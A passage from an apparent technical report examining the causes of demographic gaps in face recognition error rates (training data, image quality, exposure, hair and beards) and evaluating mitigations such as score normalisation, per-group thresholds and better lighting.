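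They then trained ArcFace on 89 mixtures of the four groups, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. The next table gives six of the results. The last column is the variance of the four accuracies, which is 0 when they are equal.

| Training mixture | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% each of the others | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 8.2 |
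| 40% African, 20% each of the others | 74.5 | 71.9 | 80.3 | 75.6 | 9.4 |
| 40% Asian, 20% each of the others | 71.2 | 71.6 | 78.8 | 73.6 | 9.2 |
| 40% Caucasian, 20% each of the others | 71.6 | 71.3 | 81.4 | 74.8 | 16.5 |
| 40% Indian, 20% each of the others | 71.1 | 71.8 | 79.7 | 74.3 | 11.3 |

The balanced mixture did not give the most equal results. Gwilliam and colleagues highlight the second row, where a slight excess of African faces cut the variance from 13.5 to 8.2 without lowering average accuracy. Chance could explain much of the improvement from that particular mixture, because in two other mixtures, both 28 per cent African, replacing 84 of the 5,000 people changed the variance from 12.2 to 9.3.

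The third row is better evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. That network was trained on twice as many African people as Caucasian people, yet it judged 80.3 per cent of Caucasian pairs correctly and only 74.5 per cent of African pairs. The extra African faces narrowed the gap from 9.0 percentage points to 5.8. Some of the remaining gap may come from the test, if its African pairs are harder. The networks were also weak by current standards because they were trained on 5,000 people, whereas one of ArcFace's original training sets had 85,000.

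In a final experiment, Gwilliam and colleagues added 12,500 photographs from one group to a balanced training set. In all but one comparison, accuracy rose more when the new photographs showed people already in the set than when they showed new people. Adding photographs of Caucasian people raised accuracy on African pairs almost as much as on Caucasian pairs. The number of people from a group in the training set is therefore a poor measure of what a network has learned about that group.

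Balancing the sexes in training data has worked no better. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment by the same team with five training sets, ranging from all men to all women. The set with equal numbers of men and women did not give equal accuracy. The most equal results came from a set that was three-quarters women, but that set generally did not give the highest accuracy for women, for men or overall.

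In one case, a heavily unbalanced training set did not make the underrepresented group harder to recognize. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) examines a network trained on VGGFace2, which has an estimated five or six white people for every Black person. According to passages quoted in Identity Week's *Study urges reappraisal of alleged racial bias in face recognition*, same-person and different-person scores were at least as far apart for Black faces as for white ones. This does not rule out extra false matches, because both sets of scores can be higher for one group. But it does mean that a shortage of training faces need not make a group's members harder to tell apart in the way the hypothesis suggests.

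### Gaps that come from the test photographs

A test can create a gap if one group's photographs are worse. Many test sets described as balanced have equal numbers of people and pictures in each group. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, show that these numbers hardly matter for one-to-one matching. They drew samples of 200, 100 and 50 people from each of eight groups, with 15, 20 and 25 pictures per person, and the score distributions barely changed.

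They argue that testers should balance the factors that do affect scores, and they built a test set that way. From VGGFace2 they selected sharp, evenly lit pictures of people facing the camera. They also removed mislabeled pictures, which can make a correct rejection look like a false non-match. The table compares their set with Balanced Faces in the Wild, which is also drawn from VGGFace2, and with a random sample of VGGFace2. Each figure is a group's false match rate divided by that of white men in the same set.

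| Group | Balanced Faces in the Wild | Random sample | Balanced on picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 16 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Black women | 36 | 31 | 30 |
| Asian men | 23 | 14 | 10 |
| Asian women | 53 | 27 | 16 |
| Indian men | 32 | 17 | 14 |
| Indian women | 33 | 27 | 25 |
| White women | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The ratio for Black men fell from 16 to 5, but most of that drop had already happened in the random sample, which was not balanced for picture quality. The fair comparison is therefore between the last two columns. It suggests that picture quality explains a good part of the gap for Asian women and very little of the gap for Black women.

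Gaps in missed matches also remained after the balancing. On a harder set of test photographs, at an overall false match rate of 1 in 100,000, an ArcFace network recognized 97.1 per cent of same-person pairs for white men and 81.6 per cent for Asian women. With an otherwise similar network trained on a different collection, Glint360K, these rates rose to 98.8 and 90.0 per cent. Since the test photographs were the same, the change must come from the training.

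A classifier assigned the people in these datasets to demographic groups, so its mistakes could blur some of the differences between groups. Those mistakes would tend to make the gaps in error rates look smaller, so they can't easily explain why the gaps persist.

### Cameras that under-expose dark skin

Dark skin reflects less light than pale skin, so less reaches the camera's sensor. Most cameras set one exposure for the whole scene. If a bright window is behind a traveller, the camera lets in less light and records a dark face at the bottom of the brightness scale.

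An ordinary image file records brightness in 256 levels. Suppose the lightest part of a face reflects twice as much light as the darkest part. On a simple linear scale, a good exposure might spread that face over levels 100 to 200. With a tenth of the light, the face occupies levels 10 to 20, so the network receives about 10 levels of brightness instead of 100, and random sensor noise hides some of the differences between them. Brightening the picture afterwards stretches the levels but can't restore detail the camera never recorded.

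If under-exposure is the cause, dark-skinned people should get lower similarity scores when two pictures of the same person are compared, because an under-exposed picture lacks detail that a well-exposed one has. The effect should also depend on the camera.

Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) tested both predictions in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*. Eleven commercial systems photographed 363 people in a controlled setting, and a single leading algorithm compared the pictures with photographs already on file. Because the people and the algorithm were the same throughout, differences between systems had to come from how they took the pictures. Cook and colleagues used the photographs on file to estimate how much light each person's skin reflected.

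Darker skin was associated with lower similarity scores between images of the same person and with longer waits at the machine. Skin reflectance had a stronger effect than sex, age, height or glasses, and it predicted scores better than self-reported race did. The size of the effect varied between camera systems, and it almost vanished in the most accurate one. A good camera could therefore nearly remove the effect without any change to the algorithm.

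A lower score does not always cause an error, but later tests by the same laboratory found errors too. Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* reports that in 2021 the median system identified 97 per cent of lighter-skinned volunteers and 93 per cent of darker-skinned ones, so it missed darker-skinned volunteers more than twice as often. The best systems identified more than 98 per cent of every group.

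By then the laboratory was measuring skin colour with a colorimeter, because photographs record it unreliably. As a rough indication, only about 60 per cent of the pictures in MEDS-II, a set of police photographs, had skin colours within the natural range (Sirotin, 2022).

Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2023), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, found that very bright face images, like very dark ones, contain less usable information. Lighting that suits dark skin can wash out pale skin, so they recommend adjusting the light for each person.

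Some failures happen before the matching algorithm receives a face. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, traced performance gaps in deployed systems to open-source software that locates the face. Retraining the matching network would not help someone whose face the detector missed. Running a second detector on the same pictures is an easy way to check for missed faces.

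### Does dark skin also cause false matches?

K. S. Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) doubted that skin colour explained false matches, though news reports often present it as the reason for every racial gap. Black and white people differ in more than skin colour, so comparing the two groups couldn't settle the question. The researchers therefore looked only at Black men in MORPH, the collection of mugshot-style pictures. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes the experiment.

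One study compared pairs of different men whose scores were just high enough to count as false matches at a rate of 1 in 10,000 with pairs from the middle of the score distribution. If dark skin caused false matches, darker-skinned men should appear more often in the high-scoring pairs. Three people rated each man's skin from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The ratings in the two sets were almost the same, both for ArcFace and for an older network.

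The skin tone ratings were a weak point because the lighting varied. In 150 pictures of one Black man, software mostly rated his skin between I and III. After the team corrected the colours using the standard grey background in each picture, his ratings mostly rose to between III and V. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) reported a second experiment, which used this correction and six raters as well as software. It again found no clear link between skin tone and false matches.

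These experiments make skin colour an unlikely explanation for the extra false matches among Black men, but they can't exclude a small effect. Almost none of the men had skin ratings of I or II, so the experiments compared medium skin with dark skin. They included no women.

Exposure may still affect false matches even if skin colour doesn't. Wu and colleagues found that images of two different people were more likely to match falsely when both were under-exposed or both were over-exposed, presumably because they had lost the detail that would have distinguished the faces. Poor lighting could therefore raise the rates of both false matches and false non-matches for dark-skinned people. But it can't explain NIST's largest gaps, which appeared in good portraits.

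### Hair, make-up and beards

Face recognition is usually less accurate for women than for men. One hypothesis is that conventions of appearance cause the gap: long hair covers part of the face, make-up changes from day to day, and beards and bald heads make men easier to tell apart. If so, the gap should shrink when researchers compare men and women whose photographs show similar amounts of face, even if they don't change the network.

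Sirotin (2021) reports that, in the test of eleven cameras, men had higher same-person scores than women when the two photographs came from different days, but not when both came from the same day. This suggests that the gap may come from things that often change between days, such as hair and make-up, rather than from bone structure.

Albiero and colleagues used software to label every pixel in the cropped pictures as face or not face. In MORPH, the face more often filled 25 to 45 per cent of the picture for women and 45 to 70 per cent for men. They blacked out the edges of every picture and paired each woman's picture with the man's picture that showed the most similar area of face. This left 4,730 pictures of each sex for white people and 12,383 of each sex for Black people.

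When researchers balanced the MORPH pictures for visible face area, women's false non-match rate equalled men's or was slightly lower in both racial groups. They did not retrain the network, whose training data included too few women. In a separate set of Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but remained, and it narrowed again when the researchers also balanced the use of make-up. Women's false match rate stayed higher than men's in the MORPH pictures, so visible face area explained only the gap in false non-matches.

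In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) tested whether hair explains the gap between men's and women's different-person scores. The software they used detected facial hair in 70 per cent of white men's pictures in MORPH and 90 per cent of Black men's. Two strangers look less alike when only one has a beard than when both are clean-shaven, so beards lower men's average different-person score. They removed all the bald and bearded men, then paired each remaining man with a woman whose hair covered nearly the same part of the picture. The table gives the d-prime between men's and women's scores for ArcFace.

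| Photographs | Different-person scores, before | After | Same-person scores, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, Black people | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| MORPH, white people | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| The team's own set, white people | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |

In the bell-curve example, Black women would have about 7.6 times as many false matches as Black men at a d-prime of 0.509 and about 1.7 times as many at 0.129, so most of the gap would disappear.

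The balanced sets were small, with 2,127 pictures of each sex for Black people and 684 for white people. Bhatta and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size to check whether chance could explain the smaller gaps. For Black people's different-person scores, the random subsets had an average gap of 0.503, with a standard deviation of 0.019, so chance cannot explain the balanced set's gap of 0.129. The near-zero gaps in same-person scores are less reliable because few people still had the two pictures needed for a same-person comparison. For white people, the random subsets varied so much that the balanced set's gap of 0.004 was only 1.6 standard deviations below their average.

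Wu and Bowyer tried similar balancing on web photographs, with mixed results. Matching the visible area of the face reduced the gap in same-person scores by about a quarter on average, though not for Indian people. Also removing men with beards widened the same-person gap. With ArcFace, the gap for Black people rose from 0.31 in the original pictures to 0.68, the opposite of what Bhatta and colleagues found in mugshots. In different-person scores, removing beards narrowed the gap for Black people but widened it for white and Indian people.

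Hair that hides the face is a well-supported cause of women's higher rate of false non-matches in mugshot-style photos. The evidence that beards explain the difference in false matches is good for mugshots of Black Americans but doubtful elsewhere.

### Do some groups have more similar faces?

In 2019 John Howard, Yevgeniy Sirotin and Arun Vemury showed that a commercial algorithm gave higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers of the same sex, race and age than to other pairs of strangers. They called this "broad homogeneity". *Feature Vector Clustering* (Vemury, Howard and Sirotin, 2022) reports that 80 per cent of false positives were between people of the same race and sex, and that NIST later found the effect in all 138 algorithms it checked.

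In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) measured how strong the effect is. They ran five commercial face algorithms and one iris-recognition algorithm on pictures of 333 people. For each algorithm, they made a table of the average score for every pair of people, then used a standard statistical method to break the table into 333 independent patterns. One pattern might, for example, separate people by nose width. They then checked whether people of the same race and sex had similar values on each pattern.

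Chance alone would produce about 3 patterns that appear to group people by race and sex. The face algorithms had an average of 14 such patterns, and this grouping accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in scores, ranging from 6 to 14 per cent across algorithms. The iris algorithm had one such pattern, no more than expected by chance.

Even ten per cent can matter because, as the bell-curve example showed, a modest shift in scores can determine which people account for most of the false matches.

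Face recognition networks may pick up on a person's demographic group because of faces themselves, because of how the networks are trained, or both. Faces must play some part, because relatives look alike and many facial features are inherited. The texture of the iris, by contrast, forms largely by chance before birth, and even identical twins have different irises. But training also rewards a network for detecting a person's group. If the training set has four groups of equal size, recognizing the group rules out three-quarters of the wrong answers. A network can therefore learn to use race without race labels, even from balanced data. Comparing face recognition with iris recognition can't separate the two explanations, because the software differs as well as the part of the body.

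False match rates differ between groups only if the software scores strangers in some groups as more similar to each other than strangers in other groups. Broad homogeneity doesn't by itself explain this difference, because if strangers were equally similar within every group, every group would have the same false match rate.

Albiero and colleagues argue, based on a clustering test, that women's faces are "inherently more similar" to one another than men's are. They used one picture of each person and had a program gradually merge the most similar ones into clusters. In the MORPH collection, women's pictures merged sooner than men's.

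The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The program measured similarity with the face recognition network's own lists of numbers, so the result largely repeats the finding that the network gives pairs of different women higher similarity scores than pairs of different men. An inherent property of faces would also not depend on the network, but the pattern slightly reversed for the Asian celebrities when the network was trained on equal numbers of men and women.

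Physical measurements avoid this circularity. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* quotes figures for young white adults in North America. The distance from the bridge of the nose to the chin varies less among women, with a standard deviation of 5.2 millimetres against 6.8 among men. The distance between the outer corners of the eyes varies slightly more among women, at 4.0 millimetres against 3.6. Two measurements can't settle whether women's faces are more alike, and these give the idea only mixed support.

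Training is the better explanation for differences between regions of the world, since some algorithms developed in China tell East Asian faces apart as well as European ones. But the number of faces in each group is not the only cause, as Gwilliam and colleagues' third row shows. The choice of faces, the pictures they appear in and the training method all seem to matter, and researchers do not yet know how much each contributes.

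### Changing one feature at a time

Most of the studies above compare real people, who differ in many ways at once, and this can mislead testers about what causes a gap. Suppose a gender classifier mislabels 20 per cent of women with short hair and 2 per cent of women with long hair, and skin colour has no effect. In the test photographs, 60 per cent of the dark-skinned women have short hair but only 10 per cent of the light-skinned women do. The error rate is then 12.8 per cent for dark-skinned women and 3.8 per cent for light-skinned women. A tester would find a threefold gap by skin colour but would be wrong to say that skin colour caused it.

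Testers could catch the mistake by balancing the photographs by hair length, but only if they thought of hair as a possible cause. An experiment that changes only skin tone, like the IBM researchers' test with edited photographs, is safer. Image generators can change features that are difficult to edit by hand.

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) applied this method to gender classification. The researchers generated faces that differed in one chosen feature and were otherwise as similar as possible. According to Albiero and colleagues' summary, hair length, facial hair, age and gender affected the error rate, but skin colour did not. Correcting for skin tone would therefore probably not close the gap in error rates.

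Testing face matching with synthetic images takes a further step, because the test needs a correct answer for whether two pictures show the same person, and a synthetic face doesn't belong to anyone. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used human judgements instead. The researchers generated 10,200 faces and made 48,000 pairs from them. They collected 555,000 judgements, including whether each pair looked like one person, and compared these with the scores of three public networks. With other attributes held as constant as the generator allowed, the networks were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces. Differences in pose or lighting between collections of real photographs therefore can't be the whole explanation for such gaps.

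The method has two weaknesses. The generator learns from real photographs, so making the skin darker may also change the nose or the hair. People also recognize faces of their own race best, so the human judgements may contain the kind of bias the experiment is meant to measure.

A November 2026 study, *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, used synthetic people to vary the imaging conditions. The same invented person can appear in a passport photograph, on a dark street, and in simulated infrared or body-camera video, which would be very hard to arrange with thousands of volunteers. On video, one system's false match rate for Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces was 2 to 2.5 times the average.

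The study also examined likelihood ratios, which forensic experts use to say how much more probable a score is if two pictures show the same person than if they don't. On simulated security-camera stills, using a single formula for everyone overstated the evidence against Afro-Caribbean people and understated the evidence against Europeans. The distortion differed between groups by a factor of up to about seven. But many facial features vary together with ancestry, so this design can isolate the effect of the camera much better than it can identify which features cause the errors.

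### From symptom to cause

A gap in error rates often has more than one cause, so each test in the table changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed. Only a developer can retrain a network, but a buyer can still learn a lot by trying a second algorithm on the same photographs, or a second camera with the same algorithm.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| More false matches for people from one region, in good photographs | Training that taught the network too little about those faces | Retrain with more and better pictures of that group and repeat the test on the same photographs |
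| More false non-matches for dark-skinned people in poor light | Under-exposure | Photograph the same people again with the light adjusted for each person |
| More false non-matches for women | Hair over the face, or make-up that changes between photographs | Compare same-day with different-day pictures, then match men and women on visible face area |
| More false matches for women than for men | Beards and baldness that make men look different from one another, or training | Remove bearded and bald men and compare again, then try another network |
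| More false matches but fewer false non-matches in one group | Scores that run high for that group | Plot both sets of scores, and check whether a higher threshold for that group brings both errors into line |
| More of both errors in one group | Poor separation of those faces, or pictures filed under the wrong name | Check the names by hand, then test a second algorithm on the corrected set |
| Failures before the system produces any score | The face detector, or a badly placed camera | Run a second detector on the same pictures, then move the camera |
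| More false positives in searches, but equal false match rates | A database with more people from that group | Repeat the searches with equal numbers from each group |
| A gap in one test set but not in others | Differences in pose, brightness or picture quality between groups | Select pictures that are similar in all three and repeat the test |

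## What methods of reducing the gaps achieve

Developers can try to reduce a gap at several stages, from choosing the training photographs to lighting the scene in front of the camera. Evaluating any method requires measuring both the gap and the overall accuracy, because the gap can shrink even when the software becomes less accurate for every group.

### Choosing the training images

Equal numbers of people under each ethnic label do not produce equal accuracy, so Neto and colleagues balanced a training set by how strongly each face resembled its labelled group. They started with BUPT-BalancedFace, which has 28,000 people in four equal groups. A small classifier, added to an existing face recognition network, gave every photograph a probability for each label. In one version, they scored each person by adding up the probabilities for that person's own label across their photographs, so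 people with many typical photographs scored highest. They then removed the lowest-scoring person from the group with the lowest average score, recalculated the averages and repeated. In another version, they averaged the probabilities instead of adding them.

The table gives the percentage of pairs from Racial Faces in the Wild that the retrained networks judged correctly. The last column is the standard deviation across the four groups.

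| People removed from training | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 94.2 | 96.7 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 1.39 |
| 3,500 at random | 93.2 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 1.39 |
| 3,500 by summed score | 94.0 | 94.3 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 0.97 |
| Half at random | 90.0 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 91.8 | 1.62 |
| Half by average score | 91.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.55 |

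Removing 3,500 people by summed score narrowed the gap without lowering average accuracy. But accuracy on African faces rose by only 0.6 percentage points, or 36 of 6,000 pairs, and removing 1,000 people at random raised it by 0.4 points. The last row has by far the smallest spread, but every group did worse than with the full training set, and the error rate on African pairs rose from 6.6 to 9.1 per cent.

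A further experiment gives clearer evidence that the choice of people in the training data matters. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring half of the African people, accuracy on African pairs was 92.8 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent when they kept only the lowest-scoring half. Some low scorers were probably mislabelled, which would exaggerate the difference. For Asian and Caucasian people, the choice of half made almost no difference. Training data therefore explain part of the gap for African faces, but even with the highest-scoring half, accuracy was still 2.2 points lower than for Caucasian faces.

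### Training on the closest strangers

During training, ArcFace compares photographs with reference directions, not with each other, so it does not train directly on the comparisons that produce false matches. Linghu and colleagues (2026) added a second training goal, supervised contrastive learning, which compares photographs with each other.

The network processes 256 photographs at a time, including same-person pairs from every ethnic group. For each photograph *a*, the most successful version of the method picks out the ten most similar photographs of other people in the same group. Training then reduces this quantity:

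$$L_a=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\ln\frac{e^{64\cos(a,p)}}{\sum_{x\in P\cup N}e^{64\cos(a,x)}}$$

Here *P* contains the other photographs of the same person, *N* contains the ten strangers, and the cosine is the similarity score. The quantity falls when same-person scores rise or the strangers' scores fall. Because of the factor of 64, a stranger with a score of 0.4 counts about 600 times as much as one with a score of 0.3. Training therefore concentrates on the strangers with the highest scores, which are the source of false matches.

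The next table compares ArcFace alone with ArcFace plus the new goal, at one threshold for all groups. Inequality is the Gini coefficient.

| Test set and network | Same-person pairs accepted (%) | FMR inequality | FNMR inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial Faces in the Wild, smaller | 74.1 → 74.7 | 0.64 → 0.58 | 0.135 → 0.119 |
| Racial Faces in the Wild, larger | 75.4 → 75.8 | 0.88 → 0.64 | 0.157 → 0.133 |
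| Balanced Faces in the Wild, smaller | 76.6 → 77.4 | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.198 → 0.178 |
| Balanced Faces in the Wild, larger | 78.0 → 79.9 | 0.64 → 0.34 | 0.216 → 0.194 |
| VGGFace2, smaller | 87.0 → 87.2 | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.133 → 0.123 |
| VGGFace2, larger | 87.9 → 88.0 | 0.87 → 0.80 | 0.144 → 0.138 |

Every figure improved, and together they are more persuasive than any single result. The false match results on Racial Faces in the Wild probably depend on so few errors that one error could account for the fall from 0.64 to 0.58. Large gaps also remain, especially on VGGFace2.

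Both versions of each network learned from the same balanced set of photographs, so the training goal must affect the gap. This helps explain why balancing the data has reduced gaps less than expected. A developer needs ethnic labels for the training photographs, but the finished system works without group labels.

Linghu and colleagues also re-tested earlier methods, with mixed results. RamFace, which adjusts ArcFace's angle, raised FMR inequality on Racial Faces in the Wild from 0.64 to 0.82 with the smaller network. They had to rebuild RamFace from its published description, so their version may differ from the original. MixFairFace, which trains on blends of different people's features, gave the lowest FNMR inequality in that test, 0.086. But on IJB-C, a large public benchmark, it accepted only 73.4 per cent of same-person pairs at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, against ArcFace's 90.9 per cent.

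### Searching for a better network design

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, tested whether the network's design affects the gap between men and women. They trained 29 published designs in 355 runs on two collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. They counted an error when the photograph ranked most similar to a test photograph showed someone else. They also counted how many photographs of other people ranked ahead of one of the right person, and called the difference between the men's and women's averages the "rank disparity".

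More accurate designs were not reliably fairer. Among the reasonably accurate networks, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2.

The researchers then searched for a design that did well on both. They started with the most accurate design, the Dual Path Network, which repeats a block of three operations. They allowed nine options for each operation, giving 729 possible designs, and also varied the training settings. A program trained candidates briefly, trained the promising ones further, and used the results to choose which combinations to try next.

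| Photographs | Network | Error (%) | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | Dual Path Network | 3.56 | 0.27 |
| VGGFace2 | Found by the search | 3.66 | 0.23 |
| CelebA | ArcFace baseline | 11.30 | 4.60 |
| CelebA | Best found by the search | 3.22 | 1.96 |

On VGGFace2 the gap narrowed slightly and the error rose slightly. The size of the gain on CelebA is unclear. It looks large if the ArcFace baseline has an error of 11.30 per cent, but the paper's text gives that error as 4.35 per cent.

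The results of Dooley and colleagues support the claim that a network's design influences the gap, but not their stronger conclusion that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". A new design could reduce the gap by compensating for a problem in the data. The new network may work partly by retaining less information about gender, since a simple classifier could correctly guess gender from its final layer only 70 per cent of the time, compared with 86 to 91 per cent for Dual Path Networks.

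The networks were also weak by current standards. The network the search found on VGGFace2 scored 96.6 per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, an old and easy benchmark. The ArcFace networks in the 2026 re-test scored 99.7 per cent on it. Rank disparity also uses no threshold, so it does not measure how often a stranger would unlock someone's phone.

### Adjusting the scores

Score normalisation leaves the network alone and rescales its output. In the simplest version tested by Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, the developer collects a separate set of labelled faces and compares different people within each group. For group *g*, this gives an average score μ and a standard deviation σ. The system then converts every new score *s* for that group:

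$$s'=\frac{s-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

Suppose scores between different people average 0.00 in group A and 0.05 in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both. The threshold is 0.401, which gives group A the FMR of 3 in 100,000 used earlier in this report. Before normalisation, the system falsely matches two strangers from group B who score 0.43. After normalisation, their score is (0.43 − 0.05) / 0.10 = 3.8, below the new threshold of 4.01, so the system rejects them.

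The effect on false non-matches depends on the same-person scores. Suppose these average 0.65 in group A, again with a standard deviation of 0.10. The table shows two possibilities for group B.

| Error rate | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches per 100,000 | 3 | 22 | 3 |
| False non-matches, if B's same-person scores average 0.70 | 0.64% | 0.14% | 0.64% |
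| False non-matches, if B's same-person scores average 0.65 | 0.64% | 0.64% | 2.3% |

If all of group B's scores are too high by the same amount, normalisation equalises both error rates. If only the different-person scores are too high, it closes the gap in false matches but opens one in false rejections. In both cases, members of group B get fewer false matches and more false rejections than before.

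The operator might instead reset the threshold to keep the total number of false matches unchanged. If each group had the same number of comparisons, both groups would then have about 13 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, so group A's rate would quadruple.

Aligning different-person scores had the same side effect in the 2024 experiments, narrowing the gaps in false matches but widening those in false non-matches. The next table shows results on VGGFace2, at an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000, for a variant that took μ and σ from comparisons between the photograph on file and photographs of other people of the same ethnicity. Inequality combines the ratios of the worst group's rate to the geometric mean across groups for both error rates, and a value of 1 means the groups have equal error rates. AdaFace, MagFace and DALIFace are newer training methods related to ArcFace.

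| Network | Same-person pairs accepted (%) | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, smaller | 93.8 → 92.9 | 3.81 → 1.59 |
| ArcFace, larger | 95.7 → 95.7 | 4.01 → 1.36 |
| AdaFace | 96.8 → 96.8 | 1.93 → 1.62 |
| MagFace | 96.9 → 96.8 | 1.84 → 2.16 |
| DALIFace | 97.0 → 96.9 | 2.35 → 1.67 |

This is a large improvement for two networks and a worse result for one. Linghu and colleagues conclude that all their techniques improve fairness without reducing accuracy, which overstates the results. Another variant raised AdaFace's inequality on Racial Faces in the Wild from 3.5 to 7.1.

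In the 2026 re-test, score normalisation cut the smaller network's FNMR inequality from 0.135 to 0.108 when all groups shared one threshold. Separate thresholds for each group hide this improvement, so average accuracy and its spread were the same before and after normalisation. Most academic papers use separate thresholds and would therefore have reported no benefit.

Subtracting a group's average score works equally well whether the group's scores were high because of the training data, the network or the faces, so we can learn little about the causes from its success.

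### A threshold for each group

In the example, normalising group B's scores has the same effect as raising its threshold from 0.401 to 0.451. Setting a separate threshold for each group is more direct. Joseph Robinson and colleagues found in *Face Recognition* (2020) that this improved performance on Balanced Faces in the Wild. A developer chooses each group's threshold to give the same FMR. The threshold is the only setting available, so the FNMRs will be equal only if the scores for same-person and different-person pairs are equally well separated in every group.

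Choosing the right threshold also requires knowing the person's group. A passport gives sex and nationality but not ethnicity, and a security camera image of an unknown person comes with no label. Software could guess the group, but a member of group B placed in group A would again face 22 false matches per 100,000, and a member of group A placed in group B would be wrongly rejected 2.3 per cent of the time instead of 0.64 per cent. People of mixed ancestry may not fit any group's threshold, and small groups provide too few comparisons to set a strict one reliably.

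For one-to-one verification, Linghu and colleagues suggest recording each person's ethnicity once, at enrolment. This avoids having to infer it at each check, but the operator then has to keep a database of its users' ethnicity.

Setting separate thresholds by race also raises legal problems. European data protection law generally forbids processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless a specific exception applies. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. That rule does not cover airport gates, but it shows that a racial cut-off can be unlawful even if its purpose is equality. American courts also apply their strictest standard of review when government treats people differently by race. Supporters can answer that a single threshold produces unequal results across groups, which may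 also be unlawful. Raising the threshold for everyone avoids the legal question but rejects more genuine users in every group.

Some researchers have tried to do without demographic labels. *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021) proposes a method that reduces the gaps while also protecting information about a person's group. In *Post-comparison mitigation of demographic bias in face recognition using fair score normalization* (2020), Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues used a program to sort faces into 100 clusters by similarity and calculate a threshold for each. When the system compares two faces, it adjusts their score according to how far their clusters' thresholds are from the overall threshold.

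On ColorFeret, a set of portraits taken under controlled conditions, this method reduced one network's false non-match rate from 31.8 to 25.5 per cent for Asian people but raised it from 10.9 to 12.8 per cent for white people. The overall rate fell from 14.6 to 13.4 per cent. In the 2024 tests, run by other researchers, the method usually lowered accuracy on Racial Faces in the Wild, and with one network it raised inequality from 4.4 to 7.6.

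### Better light

All the methods described so far work with images the camera has already recorded, whereas better lighting can add detail that those images would lack. The strongest evidence is the test of eleven commercial camera systems described earlier, in which the best system's scores were almost unrelated to skin tone.

Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, looked for a similar effect in MORPH, the collection of mugshot-style pictures. They compared same-person scores for Black and white women, leaving out men because of beards. White women had the lower scores. The researchers selected existing pairs of pictures in which the light was similar or good, rather than changing the lighting.

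In one experiment, researchers matched each white woman's pair of pictures with a Black woman's pair that differed in brightness by the same amount. Among the 1,000 best-matched pairs from each group, in which both pictures were almost equally bright, the distance between the groups' scores was 46.8 per cent smaller than in the full set. In another experiment, they kept only pairs in which at least one picture had a varied range of brightness, rather than brightness concentrated around one level. The distance was then 57.6 per cent smaller. Average scores also improved, rising by 4.7 per cent for white women and 1.3 per cent for Black women.

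Over-exposure seems to explain much of this. In 40 per cent of the white women's pictures with brightness concentrated around one level, at least a quarter of the face was nearly pure white, so the lighting in a police station can evidently disadvantage pale skin too.

However, the selection may have changed more than the light, since two equally bright pictures might also have been taken closer together in time. Pangelinan and colleagues also did not examine scores for pairs of different people, so their results do not show whether better light would reduce false matches. Photographing the same people under old and new lamps would answer both questions.

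### The 2020 FairFace Challenge

*FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (Sixta, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of an early competition in which teams could combine any methods. The competition used 152,917 images of 6,139 people, whom annotators had labelled by gender and as light- or dark-skinned. Despite its name, it did not use the FairFace dataset. The organisers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect system. Their bias scores measured how far this area differed between the best- and worst-served groups, after allowing for age, pose, glasses and picture type.

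| Entry | Accuracy | Bias, same-person pairs | Bias, different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.859 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| Winner | 0.99997 | 0.00006 | 0.00001 |

The winning team reduced the influence of easy pairs during training and added a second network for hard cases. The runners-up removed photographs from over-represented groups, added outside data and combined eight networks.

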